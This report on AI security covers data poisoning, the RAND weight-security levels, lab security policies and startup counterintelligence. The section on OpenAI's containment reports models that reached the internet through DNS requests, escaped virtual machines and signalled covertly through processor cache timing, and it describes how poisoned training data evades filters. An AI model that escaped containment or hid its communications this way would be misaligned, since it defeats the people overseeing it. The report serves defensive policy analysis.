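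Limiting vendors' access reduces the damage when one of them is compromised. An AI developer can give a data firm one project at a time under a neutral name, delete shared files when the work ends, and keep discussion of unreleased models out of software that connects to other vendors' products. But a firm can't write training examples without knowing what they are for. Evaluators can often work inside the developer's systems instead of receiving a copy of the model, though the developer then has to verify who is logging in.

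### Checking data and models

Provenance records show where each dataset and model came from and who has changed it since. A company can use them to trace a problem to its source and remove everything else from that supplier. They are less useful for web text, much of which is anonymous, and an accurate record of a document's origin doesn't show that its contents are harmless. Even reputable sources can be altered. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is more than twice the share that Hu and colleagues needed.

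Filtering out suspicious documents offers limited protection against poisoning. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used and a filter catches 90% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough for the attack to work. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also read like ordinary technical writing, which left little for a filter to recognize.

A company that downloads an open model can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published. This detects a file that was swapped on a sharing platform, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer published it.

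Testing for backdoors, like filtering, is difficult because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore put more weight on controlling what an agent does. The agent runs in a closed environment, another program checks each command before it runs, and a person approves the risky ones. These controls work whatever the trigger is, and they would have limited the stray test agents in July. They would not catch a backdoor that made a coding agent write subtly insecure software, since every command it ran would look normal. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data could plant that kind of behavior as durably.

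## Security levels and what it takes to reach them

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are packages of known measures for protecting model weights. Each level is meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number. RAND drew on interviews with 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It calls the levels rough benchmarks, not a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

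### What each level adds

Each level includes every measure in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures added | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, encryption where practical, a log of who opens the weights | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, break-in tests by an outside firm | Qualified people on call at all hours |
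| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few central copies, access to weights only through restrictive software, two-person approval of sensitive code, an insider program | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Weights in physically separate systems, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, no phones near the weights | About 100 or more, with a veto over risky products |
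| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Networks with no outside connection, sealed devices that run a model without releasing its weights, armed guards | A further team that hunts for unknown software flaws |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require ordinary good practice, and the main difficulty at SL2 is leaving no gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, defenders assume the attacker already has some access. At SL4, they stop trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

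RAND's SL3 includes the measures that US government contractors must take to protect sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 adds the strictest federal requirements for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for top-secret material.

RAND calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even after an attacker has broken all the others. If a state attacker had a 50% chance of defeating any one layer, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These figures don't hold if the layers share a weak point. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that administrator's login.

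RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation SL4 requires. It judged SL5 "currently not possible" because companies would first have to develop several of the measures, most importantly the sealed device, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the work may take years. RAND generally advises a company to finish one level before paying for the next, but a company that must move up several levels quickly should start the slowest work early.

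The specialists disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because experts dispute the SL4 measures, a company that adopts all of them still has to test whether they work.

### Who may read the weights, level by level

At SL2, everyone on the relevant development team may access the weights. Each person must confirm their identity with a physical security key, and the company logs every access. Researchers may copy the weights to another internal server, as long as the company prevents insecure copies or regularly searches for them.

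The biggest change comes at SL3, where even authorized staff can no longer simply open the file. RAND offers three alternatives:

- Staff use a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that sends a question to the model and returns the answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a system that releases very little data. RAND caps this group at 100 people.
- Staff work freely with the weights on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND caps this group at 50.

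Only 20 people may be authorized to copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Permissions expire, and anyone with access to the weights undergoes extensive screening every six months. For the second alternative, RAND suggests limiting each researcher to 1 gigabyte of output per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to steal a 2-terabyte model, or about ten years if it were compressed 16-fold.

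SL4 adds no new numerical caps but narrows access. All connections to the weights pass through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs and accepts only simple requests, such as a question for the model. Even two people together need further approval to enter the protected area. Changes to the code that controls access must wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Staff with direct access go through checks modeled on those for Americans who work with nuclear weapons.

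At SL5, nobody can read the weights of a model that serves customers, because they stay inside the sealed device. Researchers who need direct access to weights work on an isolated network, always with another authorized person present. Several people must review any data before it leaves that network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month in total. Compressed 16-fold, the 2-terabyte model could leave within that limit in less than three months, so security depends more on the reviewers than on the cap.

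These rules hinder useful work even at SL3. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) gives its users full access to the weights. Researchers at that level would have to rebuild such tools or work in the closed room.

### What Anthropic promises

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the commitments are voluntary. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a commitment to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the company has suitable protections.

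Anthropic made that promise early and has since weakened it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and names a RAND level only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For its own models, it promises to maintain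 or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which it designed against non-state attackers. If its models reach the automation threshold, it also plans ambitious research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgment that protection against the strongest states is not currently possible. But RAND said this about SL5, and Anthropic recommends SL4. The argument about competitors also applies better to a pause than to security. A company that pauses gives up its lead, while reaching SL4 may slow a company's research but also makes its weights harder for rivals to steal.

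Outside readers disagreed about how much had changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 but pointed out that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company plan that falls short of them is presumably insufficient. A defender of the change replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop commitments its competitors did not match.

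The new policy is less demanding, but it makes public the gap between what Anthropic promises and what it thinks the most dangerous models would require. Anthropic has not promised to close that gap. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet legal duties in California and the EU, does not specify a RAND security level. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, limits how much data authorized staff can draw from them, screens its personnel and hires outsiders to test its defenses. It also cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security certifications.

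The certifications show that an outside auditor has checked how OpenAI manages security, but not which attackers it could stop. Several of the controls resemble RAND's SL3 measures. However, OpenAI does not say how many people can reach the weights or how tight its limits are, and an outsider would need both figures to assign a level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ties safeguards to the danger of the model. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place during the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a board committee oversees them.

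There is little independent evidence about either company's security. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that a few advanced AI companies had begun some SL4 work and that others were far below SL2, without naming them. When Gekker and colleagues asked participants to rank the most important tasks in AI security, protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Until such protocols exist, readers have to take most of the companies' security descriptions on trust.

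### OpenAI cuts its training systems off from the internet

OpenAI's own models, rather than spies, prompted its largest public change to containment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI closed many of the internet connections available to models in training but kept some for measurements, logs and login checks. On September 20 a model exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the model reached the chatbot through DNS requests, which look up websites' numerical addresses.

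OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1, then resumed it without internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) describes three barriers. Software sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes on sale.

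A central system called Control Room gives every research job an identity, and the software running a model must get authorization from it before producing output. Staff or a monitoring model can stop a job, which takes up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output until it recovers.

OpenAI tested the barriers by telling teams of its strongest models to escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the models found flaws in "almost every one" of the services that still had limited internet access. Some models escaped their virtual machines. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents also communicated secretly by changing data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI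 says it fixed the flaws it found and added checks to its monitoring.

A spy who got inside the cluster could have used the same flaws to send data out, so the changes also help against theft. The changes still fall short of RAND's SL5, under which researchers work with the weights on site. If staff can connect from elsewhere, an intruder with a stolen login may be able to connect too.

The episode is also evidence about how much strict security hinders AI development. In September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, tired of people telling the company to disconnect its models from the internet, explained that training needs many outside resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that the company then built a large stored collection of web pages for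 its models to use instead of the internet. A measure that had seemed unworkable proved workable within weeks, though OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

### Work toward SL5

The main effort to make SL5 possible is the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now.

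The group's first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds 43 security controls to an existing catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to plan. The goal is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Chips are a major obstacle. According to the standard's *Security Architecture* section, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so a thief who controlled that processor might defeat it. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to resist, and current systems don't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the main processor, but it is still some way from being a product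 that companies can buy in large numbers.

The US government has also started work on standards. In July 2026, NIST published a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included presentations on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 controls.

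Existing standards leave gaps that these projects could fill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, these standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking radio signals. It also warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster. Operators may hesitate to shut down an infected system because idle chips are expensive.

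Gekker and colleagues' agenda, published in July, shows how much SL5 depends on governments. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as most important, followed by better sharing of threat information. Joint investment with government, for security that no company could justify commercially, ranked sixth. Neither of the hardware projects that SL5 needs, confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights, was among the six most cost-effective tasks. The most cost-effective were a shared library of security guidance and a set of specifications for testing defenses against top-tier attackers. Some of the agenda's authors sell such tests.

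Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to move faster. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach SL5.

### Whether AI companies need near-military security

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities. He argues that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, and that secure data centers take years to build while models improve within months. He would leave most AI unregulated but require government-audited data centers, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that treats the methods as state secrets for the riskiest models.

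Arnold relies on a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to insiders. Gladstone reported that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, and that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property. No public case confirms the second claim, but the first is consistent with what Iranian drones did to Amazon's data centers.

The main objection is that such security would slow research. Thiergart, who wants SL5, gives the best evidence for this objection. She says the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would be too expensive for AI companies, that clearances take too long, and that many technical staff are not US citizens. Few engineers would move to a remote data center. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centers off from the internet would in effect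 mean moving research teams into them. According to InfoCom, he doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

Thiergart proposes adapting government methods where they fit, designing new ones elsewhere, and making AI systems much simpler so that there is less to defend. She would accept foreign staff who pass new kinds of vetting. How well this works depends on how much the security slows research, which nobody has measured publicly.

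In the earlier worked example, a rival six months behind that stole the weights of every release would gain about two months on average. If SL5 slowed the American company by 17%, the company would lose two months of its lead in the first year and more each year after that, whereas at 5% it would take more than three years to lose two months. By this rough comparison, which considers only the race, SL5 is a bad choice if the slowdown is 17% and a reasonable one if it is 5%.

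A smaller state or a terrorist group could misuse stolen weights without the large clusters and research teams needed to exploit stolen methods. This is one reason for a company to guard its weights heavily even if its methods, which are harder to protect, leak anyway.

Thiergart's reply is about sabotage. If AI systems begin to do much of AI research, she expects progress to accelerate so quickly that a company set back by even a few weeks might never recover. Rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other, even if they had nothing left to steal from each other. This is a good argument for high security, but not for relying on RAND's levels alone, since a company could follow the SL5 list and still be vulnerable to someone who corrupts its training data.

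Strict security also reduces outside scrutiny. At SL4, RAND would never let third parties access the weights, and the company would keep details of its security system secret. Independent researchers could query a model but not examine its internal workings. Arnold, who has written about the harms of government secrecy, replies that transparency cannot stop spies. That is true, but it doesn't answer the worry that the public would know less about the most dangerous systems. Companies could let vetted outside researchers work in the same closed rooms as their own staff and publish their conclusions, though this would require an exception to RAND's SL4 rule on access.

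Limiting access also risks concentrating power. If only a few dozen people can work directly with the most capable models, and a government decides who gets clearance, those people and that government gain influence that outsiders cannot easily check. Security controls can reduce this risk as well as add to it. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic says companies should be able to stop even their chief executive from using internal models to cause catastrophic harm. Approval rules and access logs can do this only if the people who review them do not report to the chief executive.

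The SL5 Task Force's approach avoids some of these costs for now, because a company can prepare buildings and hardware before imposing the strictest working rules on its researchers. But if switching to SL5 takes six months and the company releases a model every four months, it must still choose SL5 one or two releases ahead, before it knows how capable the model that needs protecting will be.

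## Why early-stage AI startups are poorly defended

RAND's third security level calls for at least two dozen security staff, which is more people than many AI startups employ. Yet a startup may own a model or training method that a foreign intelligence service would want. For many AI providers the trained model is the entire product, as Jain and colleagues point out, so a competitor who copies it can wipe out the provider's advantage.

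### How the weaknesses build up

Most startups depend on money from venture capital firms, which buy shares in many young companies and hope that a few grow very fast. Founders who spend this money on engineers can show investors a better product at the next funding round, but the most they can show for spending on security is that nothing went wrong.

John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all", according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He thought this was especially true when investors press companies to launch quickly. An analyst at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI), the US Air Force's counterintelligence agency, gave a similar account of startups in general. Both accounts are impressions from people who advise companies, not survey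 results, but the two see startups from different positions.

Even less measured evidence supports the pressure to ship as a cause. In *Legacy security is the real enterprise AI bottleneck*, the blogger msuiche asserts without support that startup data breaches happen roughly once a day, and blames founders who build fast without first working out who might attack them. The post also gives a more useful example. In early 2026 Lovable, a company whose AI builds apps from a description, reorganized its permissions code and accidentally reopened public access to chats that users thought were private.

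Startups also hire security staff late. *The First Security Hire Rule of Thumb* (ramimac, 2024) quotes a benchmark of 30 to 100 employees for the first full-time security hire, so a 20-person company usually has none. ramimac's own rule is to hire when security becomes an unavoidable distraction from growth. That rule works for problems that interrupt the business, such as audits, website attacks or customers' security questionnaires, but it works badly for espionage, which may never do so.

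Until a startup makes its first security hire, engineers look after security in their spare time, and the easiest arrangement is to give everyone access to everything. In a team of five, most people probably do need most of the files. This becomes a problem when the company grows and nobody withdraws the access. This pattern is plausible, but no public study has measured how many people can open the model weights at a typical startup.

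Startups rent most of their computers from cloud companies. A large cloud company guards its buildings far better than a startup could, but the customer still has to choose the right settings. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), based on more than 1,200 organizations, found that 87% to 98% of those using cloud AI services had not set up their own encryption keys. The big cloud companies encrypt stored data by default with keys they control, so Orca, which sells cloud security, overstates the problem when it calls encryption "effectively absent". Still, a customer with its own key has an extra way to cut off access. The organizations were not all startups, so the figures can't show that startups do worse than others.

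Finally, startups are poorly defended because they don't bear the whole cost of a theft. Gekker and colleagues note that stolen weights can harm a country's competitiveness and let people misuse a model without its safeguards. Suppose a theft would cost the company $20 million and everyone else $80 million, and a $1 million-a-year security program would cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 6%. The program would save the company an expected $800,000 a year, so the founder turns it down, even though it would save the company and the public a combined $4 million a year. Nobody has measured the public's actual share of the cost.

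Business customers often ask about security before they buy, which pushes startups to improve it. But they mostly care about their own data, and a startup can satisfy them without protecting its model weights from spies.

Today's large laboratories were recently at the same stage. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small nonprofit research group, and seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, investigated OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that security was often lacking, according to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*. Weak security habits can evidently outlast a company's early years. An intelligence service that gets into a promising startup may also keep its access as the company grows.

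### Leaked keys at leading AI companies

Programs log in to other services with keys, long strings of characters that work like passwords. If a programmer leaves a key in published code, anyone who looks can find it. In 2025 the security company Wiz searched for such leaks at the private AI companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at about 30 of them, or 65% of those with a presence on GitHub.

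Wiz searched beyond the companies' main pages, including old versions of code, deleted copies of projects, automated logs, and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public projects and 28 members, which suggests that good practice can prevent them.

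One of the keys, in a deleted copy of a project, gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Other keys belonging to employees of the same company exposed the training data behind many of its private models. A spy who found these keys could have used them without breaking in, recruiting anyone or being a skilled hacker.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings about leaks either never reached the company or got no response, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. LangChain and ElevenLabs, two of the companies Wiz named, fixed their leaks promptly.

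Wiz sells tools that find leaked keys and started from the hypothesis that any AI company with enough code on GitHub "DEFINITELY" had exposed some. It did not compare AI companies with others or report any misuse of the keys. Forbes's list also favors successful companies and includes established ones such as Anthropic. A 20-person startup has less code that could expose keys, but fewer people to notice a leak. Wiz's findings are still the best quantitative evidence that young AI companies hand out powerful keys and have nobody clearly in charge of them.

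### Investors who ask to see the technology

Startups that need money expect to show their work to strangers, which lets a foreign intelligence service gain access to it without hacking. In 2023, FBI officials named foreign commercial investment as a legal route to AI know-how, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*.

The US government's fullest warning about this route is *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024), from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that coordinates counterintelligence. The first risk it describes arises during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying shares. An investor expresses interest, asks for technical files to evaluate the company, and then withdraws but keeps the files. Some American and European companies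 have alleged that Chinese investors did this.

In one British case, a company agreed to a takeover by a Chinese investor and began transferring technology in return for part of the price. The investor then abandoned the deal, leaving the company close to bankruptcy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Protecting your business through securing innovation* (2023), the chairman in what appears to be the same case reportedly said of the investor that "they didn't need the shell".

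An investor who completes the deal may get longer-lasting access. Investment contracts often entitle the investor to regular reports, and some also grant a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. The investor may hide the source of the money by sending it through a fund in another country. An investor can also become a limited partner, who puts money into a fund that others manage. Some limited partners are passive, but others gain influence over the companies the fund invests in or see their data.

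A foreign stake can hurt a startup even if the investor learns none of its secrets. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* (2025) reports a warning from James Mulvenon, the chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, that foreign investors can buy into Pentagon-funded startups and so restrict further government investment in them. US agencies that award certain small-business research grants must check applicants for foreign risk, and a company that fails the check may lose the money.

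The center acknowledges that some of its warning signs are also routine, legal tactics, and it does not report how often investors steal technology. Founders who treated every foreign investor as a spy would lose legitimate funding. An investor's requests are a better guide to risk than nationality. A prospective investor can query the model and examine its test results, but has little reason to need the weights or training code before investing.

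Joint ventures carry a similar risk, because a partner needs to understand the technology to use it. *The Threat*, published by Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), gives the example of high-speed trains. Bombardier, Kawasaki, Siemens and Alstom each formed a joint venture with one of two Chinese state-owned companies. According to NPSA, Chinese firms allegedly began building trains based on the foreign technology within three years, and broke license terms that limited its use to China. A startup that installed its model on a partner's servers abroad would be less able to enforce such terms than these four large manufacturers, which had plenty of lawyers.

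### Competitions and accelerators

Some foreign organizations collect startup pitches on a large scale. On September 4, 2025, American and Canadian intelligence agencies issued a bulletin on foreign-run pitch competitions, where founders present their companies to judges for prizes and investment. The Government of Canada published the text as *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups*, and AFOSI, which helped produce it, publicized it to American companies.

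The bulletin's main example is the China Association for Science and Technology, a body tied to the Chinese state. It has run a yearly worldwide competition since 2016 and received more than 7,400 project pitches, including 2,032 from 50 countries in 2024. In separate competitions that year, a Chinese city government accepted only pitches in seven technologies from its industrial policies, including semiconductors. It pressed the winners to set up a business in the city and hand over banking and passport details.

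Prizes can include "preincubation" support, such as office space, advice and introductions, which is an early form of what startup accelerators offer. This support helps a new company, but it also exposes the founders' work to the organizers for months. A company that opens an office in China also comes under Chinese laws that can require it to share data.

The agencies have not published a case of an AI company losing a model this way, and the 7,400 figure is the number of pitches, not thefts. The organizers say they want to attract foreign talent, as many governments do. The danger for most contestants is disclosing too much too early. In some countries, publicly describing an invention before applying for a patent makes it ineligible for one.

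Startups are "not thinking about counterintelligence", an AFOSI analyst told Brading in *New bulletin warns startups of foreign threats, AFOSI says*. The analyst said adversaries use legal arrangements, such as partnerships, funding and licensing agreements, to gain access quietly.

### When the US government can review a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2024). These stakes must also give the investor at least one of three rights, which the law firm Carter Ledyard lists as access to important non-public technical information,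 a board or observer seat, and a say in key decisions beyond voting its shares.

| What a foreign investor does | Company in one of the three sensitive categories | Any other US company |
|---|---|---|
| Buys control | CFIUS can review | CFIUS can review |
| Buys a small stake with one of the three rights | CFIUS can review | Outside its powers |
| Buys a small stake with none of them | Outside its powers | Outside its powers |
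| Sees technical files, then walks away | No deal left to review | No deal left to review |

The last row matters most to a startup because the committee can block a purchase but can't retrieve information a would-be buyer has already read.

It is not always obvious whether an AI startup falls into a sensitive category. Dechert's *Implementing FIRRMA* explains that "critical technology" includes military items and certain items on the Commerce Department's export-control list. A model could therefore be very valuable and still not be a critical technology, though the company might qualify as sensitive because of the personal data it holds.

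Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Proskauer's *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA* explains that the 2020 rules generally require companies to file only for some investments in critical technology and for deals that give a foreign government a substantial interest.

CFIUS can also act after a deal closes. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, helped lead a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, an American startup designing AI chips. CFIUS later told the fund to sell its shares, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The order came amid US concern about ties between Gulf funds and China, but nobody has publicly accused Prosperity7 of taking technology. Neither Rain nor the fund responded to Bloomberg. After such an order, the startup has to find a new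 shareholder at short notice, and the former shareholder keeps anything it learned.

### A 20-person company with one valuable model

The best general advice for a company this small is Secure Innovation, which Britain first published in 2021 and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) later adopted. It advises companies to identify their most valuable assets, restrict access to them, and check partners, investors and new staff. It also says that small companies cannot protect everything and have to prioritize, MeriTalk reported. The guide covers all emerging technology, so it doesn't say which steps an AI company should take first.

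Suppose a company of 20 people has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. In its first year, the company can devote $150,000 and a quarter of one engineer's time to security. Hiring a full-time security specialist would use up most of that money.

This company's model file is smaller than a frontier developer's, so its size gives much less protection against theft. Copying it out at 1 megabyte per second would take 39 hours, compared with 23 days for the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. Compressed to four bits per weight, the file would take under ten hours to copy and would fit on a cheap USB drive.

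The table ranks the steps from most to least urgent. The order is a judgment, based on the Secure Innovation advice, the US bulletins and Wiz's findings.

| Rank | Step | Main threat it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| | **First month** | |
| 1 | List every copy of the weights and training code, and who can open each | Copies nobody is watching |
| 2 | Delete spare copies and cut access to the weights from 20 people to four | Theft through any employee's account |
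| 3 | Require physical security keys for email, code and cloud accounts | Stolen passwords |
| 4 | Search company and personal code accounts for leaked keys, and cancel them | Leaks like those Wiz found |
| 5 | Put one founder in charge of security and publish an address for warnings | Ignored reports |
| | **First year** | |
| 6 | Move the weights to a separate cloud account with alerts, a limit on outgoing data and the company's own encryption key | An intruder who reaches the everyday systems |
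| 7 | Check new staff and contractors in person, and end access on the day someone leaves | Impostors and departing employees |
| 8 | Delay routine software updates by a day or more | Malicious packages |
| 9 | Pay an outside firm to try to break in, then write an incident plan | Gaps the team has missed |
| | **Before a large funding round** | |
| 10 | Decide what investors may see at each stage, and keep the weights and training code out of it | Theft during due diligence |
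| 11 | Find out who owns each investor and where its money comes from | Hidden foreign owners |
| 12 | Ask a lawyer whether CFIUS could review the deal, and refuse rights to technical information | A forced sale, or lasting access for an investor |
| 13 | Reserve part of the new money for a full-time security engineer | Work that grows with the company |

The inventory comes first, as Carlin also recommended, because it is cheap and the next steps depend on it. The first five steps require little more than security keys and a few weeks of work, so even a company with no security budget could take them.

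The break-in test comes later because a test in the first month would mostly find problems the team already knows about. The encryption key ranks below deleting copies because the key doesn't stop a thief who has the login of someone allowed to use the weights.

Startups have to check investors before the funding round, while they can still refuse a request. Founders often rely on non-disclosure agreements, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation* describes these as a deterrent and fallback that is unlikely to stop a hostile actor. These agreements also offer little protection if no court in the investor's home country will enforce them. The same rules should apply to pitch competitions, and founders should file any patent application before they pitch.

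Security-minded investors could speed this up by writing security requirements into funding agreements, as the Five Eyes guidance suggests. Startups under investor pressure to cut corners would then have a reason not to. A startup might even ask for such a requirement, because it would help keep the security budget from being cut to meet the next product deadline.

If the company took all 13 steps, it would stop most amateurs and make attacks difficult for a lone professional hacker. It would still fall short of RAND's second security level, which requires qualified people on call at all hours.

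A criminal gang would probably get in, perhaps through a supplier. Any of the four people with access could copy the weights onto a drive for money, under threat or out of resentment. A rule that two of them must approve each copy would help, but one engineer may run the system that enforces it. A leading intelligence service could use all these routes at once, and nothing a company of this size can afford would reliably stop it.

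The company could instead keep its weights inside a larger partner's guarded systems and let its own staff work with them there. That would protect the weights better against outsiders, but the company would depend on the partner's employees, and the partner might later become a competitor.

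## What working with the FBI and other agencies involves

A company that cannot stop a foreign intelligence service alone can ask its government for help. In the United States, several agencies with different jobs provide this help. President Trump has told some of them to build partnerships with AI companies, but not the FBI, which investigates spies.

### Who does what

The FBI leads the investigation of foreign spying inside the United States. It is both an intelligence service and a police force, so a company's report may contribute to a study of a foreign service's methods, a criminal case, or both. Each of the bureau's more than 50 field offices has a private-sector coordinator, whose job is to know the companies in the area. A company does best to meet its coordinator before anything has gone wrong.

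| Office | What it does | When an AI company would turn to it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI field office | Investigates foreign spying and theft of trade secrets | An employee reports an approach, or secrets may be missing |
| InfraGard | Links the FBI with individuals in business, universities and local government, who must pass an FBI check to join | It wants warnings and local contacts |
| Domestic Security Alliance Council | Links the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security with the security chiefs of large companies | The same, once it is large enough |
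| AI Security Center, National Security Agency (NSA) | Shares intelligence about hackers and advises on securing AI systems | A state may be attacking its systems |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps defend civilian networks and publishes warnings about software flaws | An intruder is in its network |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Oversees security at companies that do classified work | It holds a government security clearance, in which case it must report suspicious contacts |
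| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of controlled technology; tests AI models | Controlled technology may have gone abroad |
| Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI) | Protects technology the Air Force depends on | The Air Force funds its work |

AFOSI is the most active of these among startups. According to Brading, it has had eight units in technology centers from Silicon Valley to Boston since 2020, and they work with universities and young companies. A startup without military ties would normally go to the FBI.

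Some of these offices have new names because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency's AI Security Center now goes by that name. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already offers free services to defense contractors. The Commerce Department's testing office, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

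In Britain, two agencies advise companies. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, covers staff, buildings and investors, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, covers networks. MI5 officers have no power of arrest, so a British company can get advice on a suspicious approach without going to the police. An American company can get both advice and an investigation from the FBI, but it is harder to ask the FBI a question without starting an inquiry.

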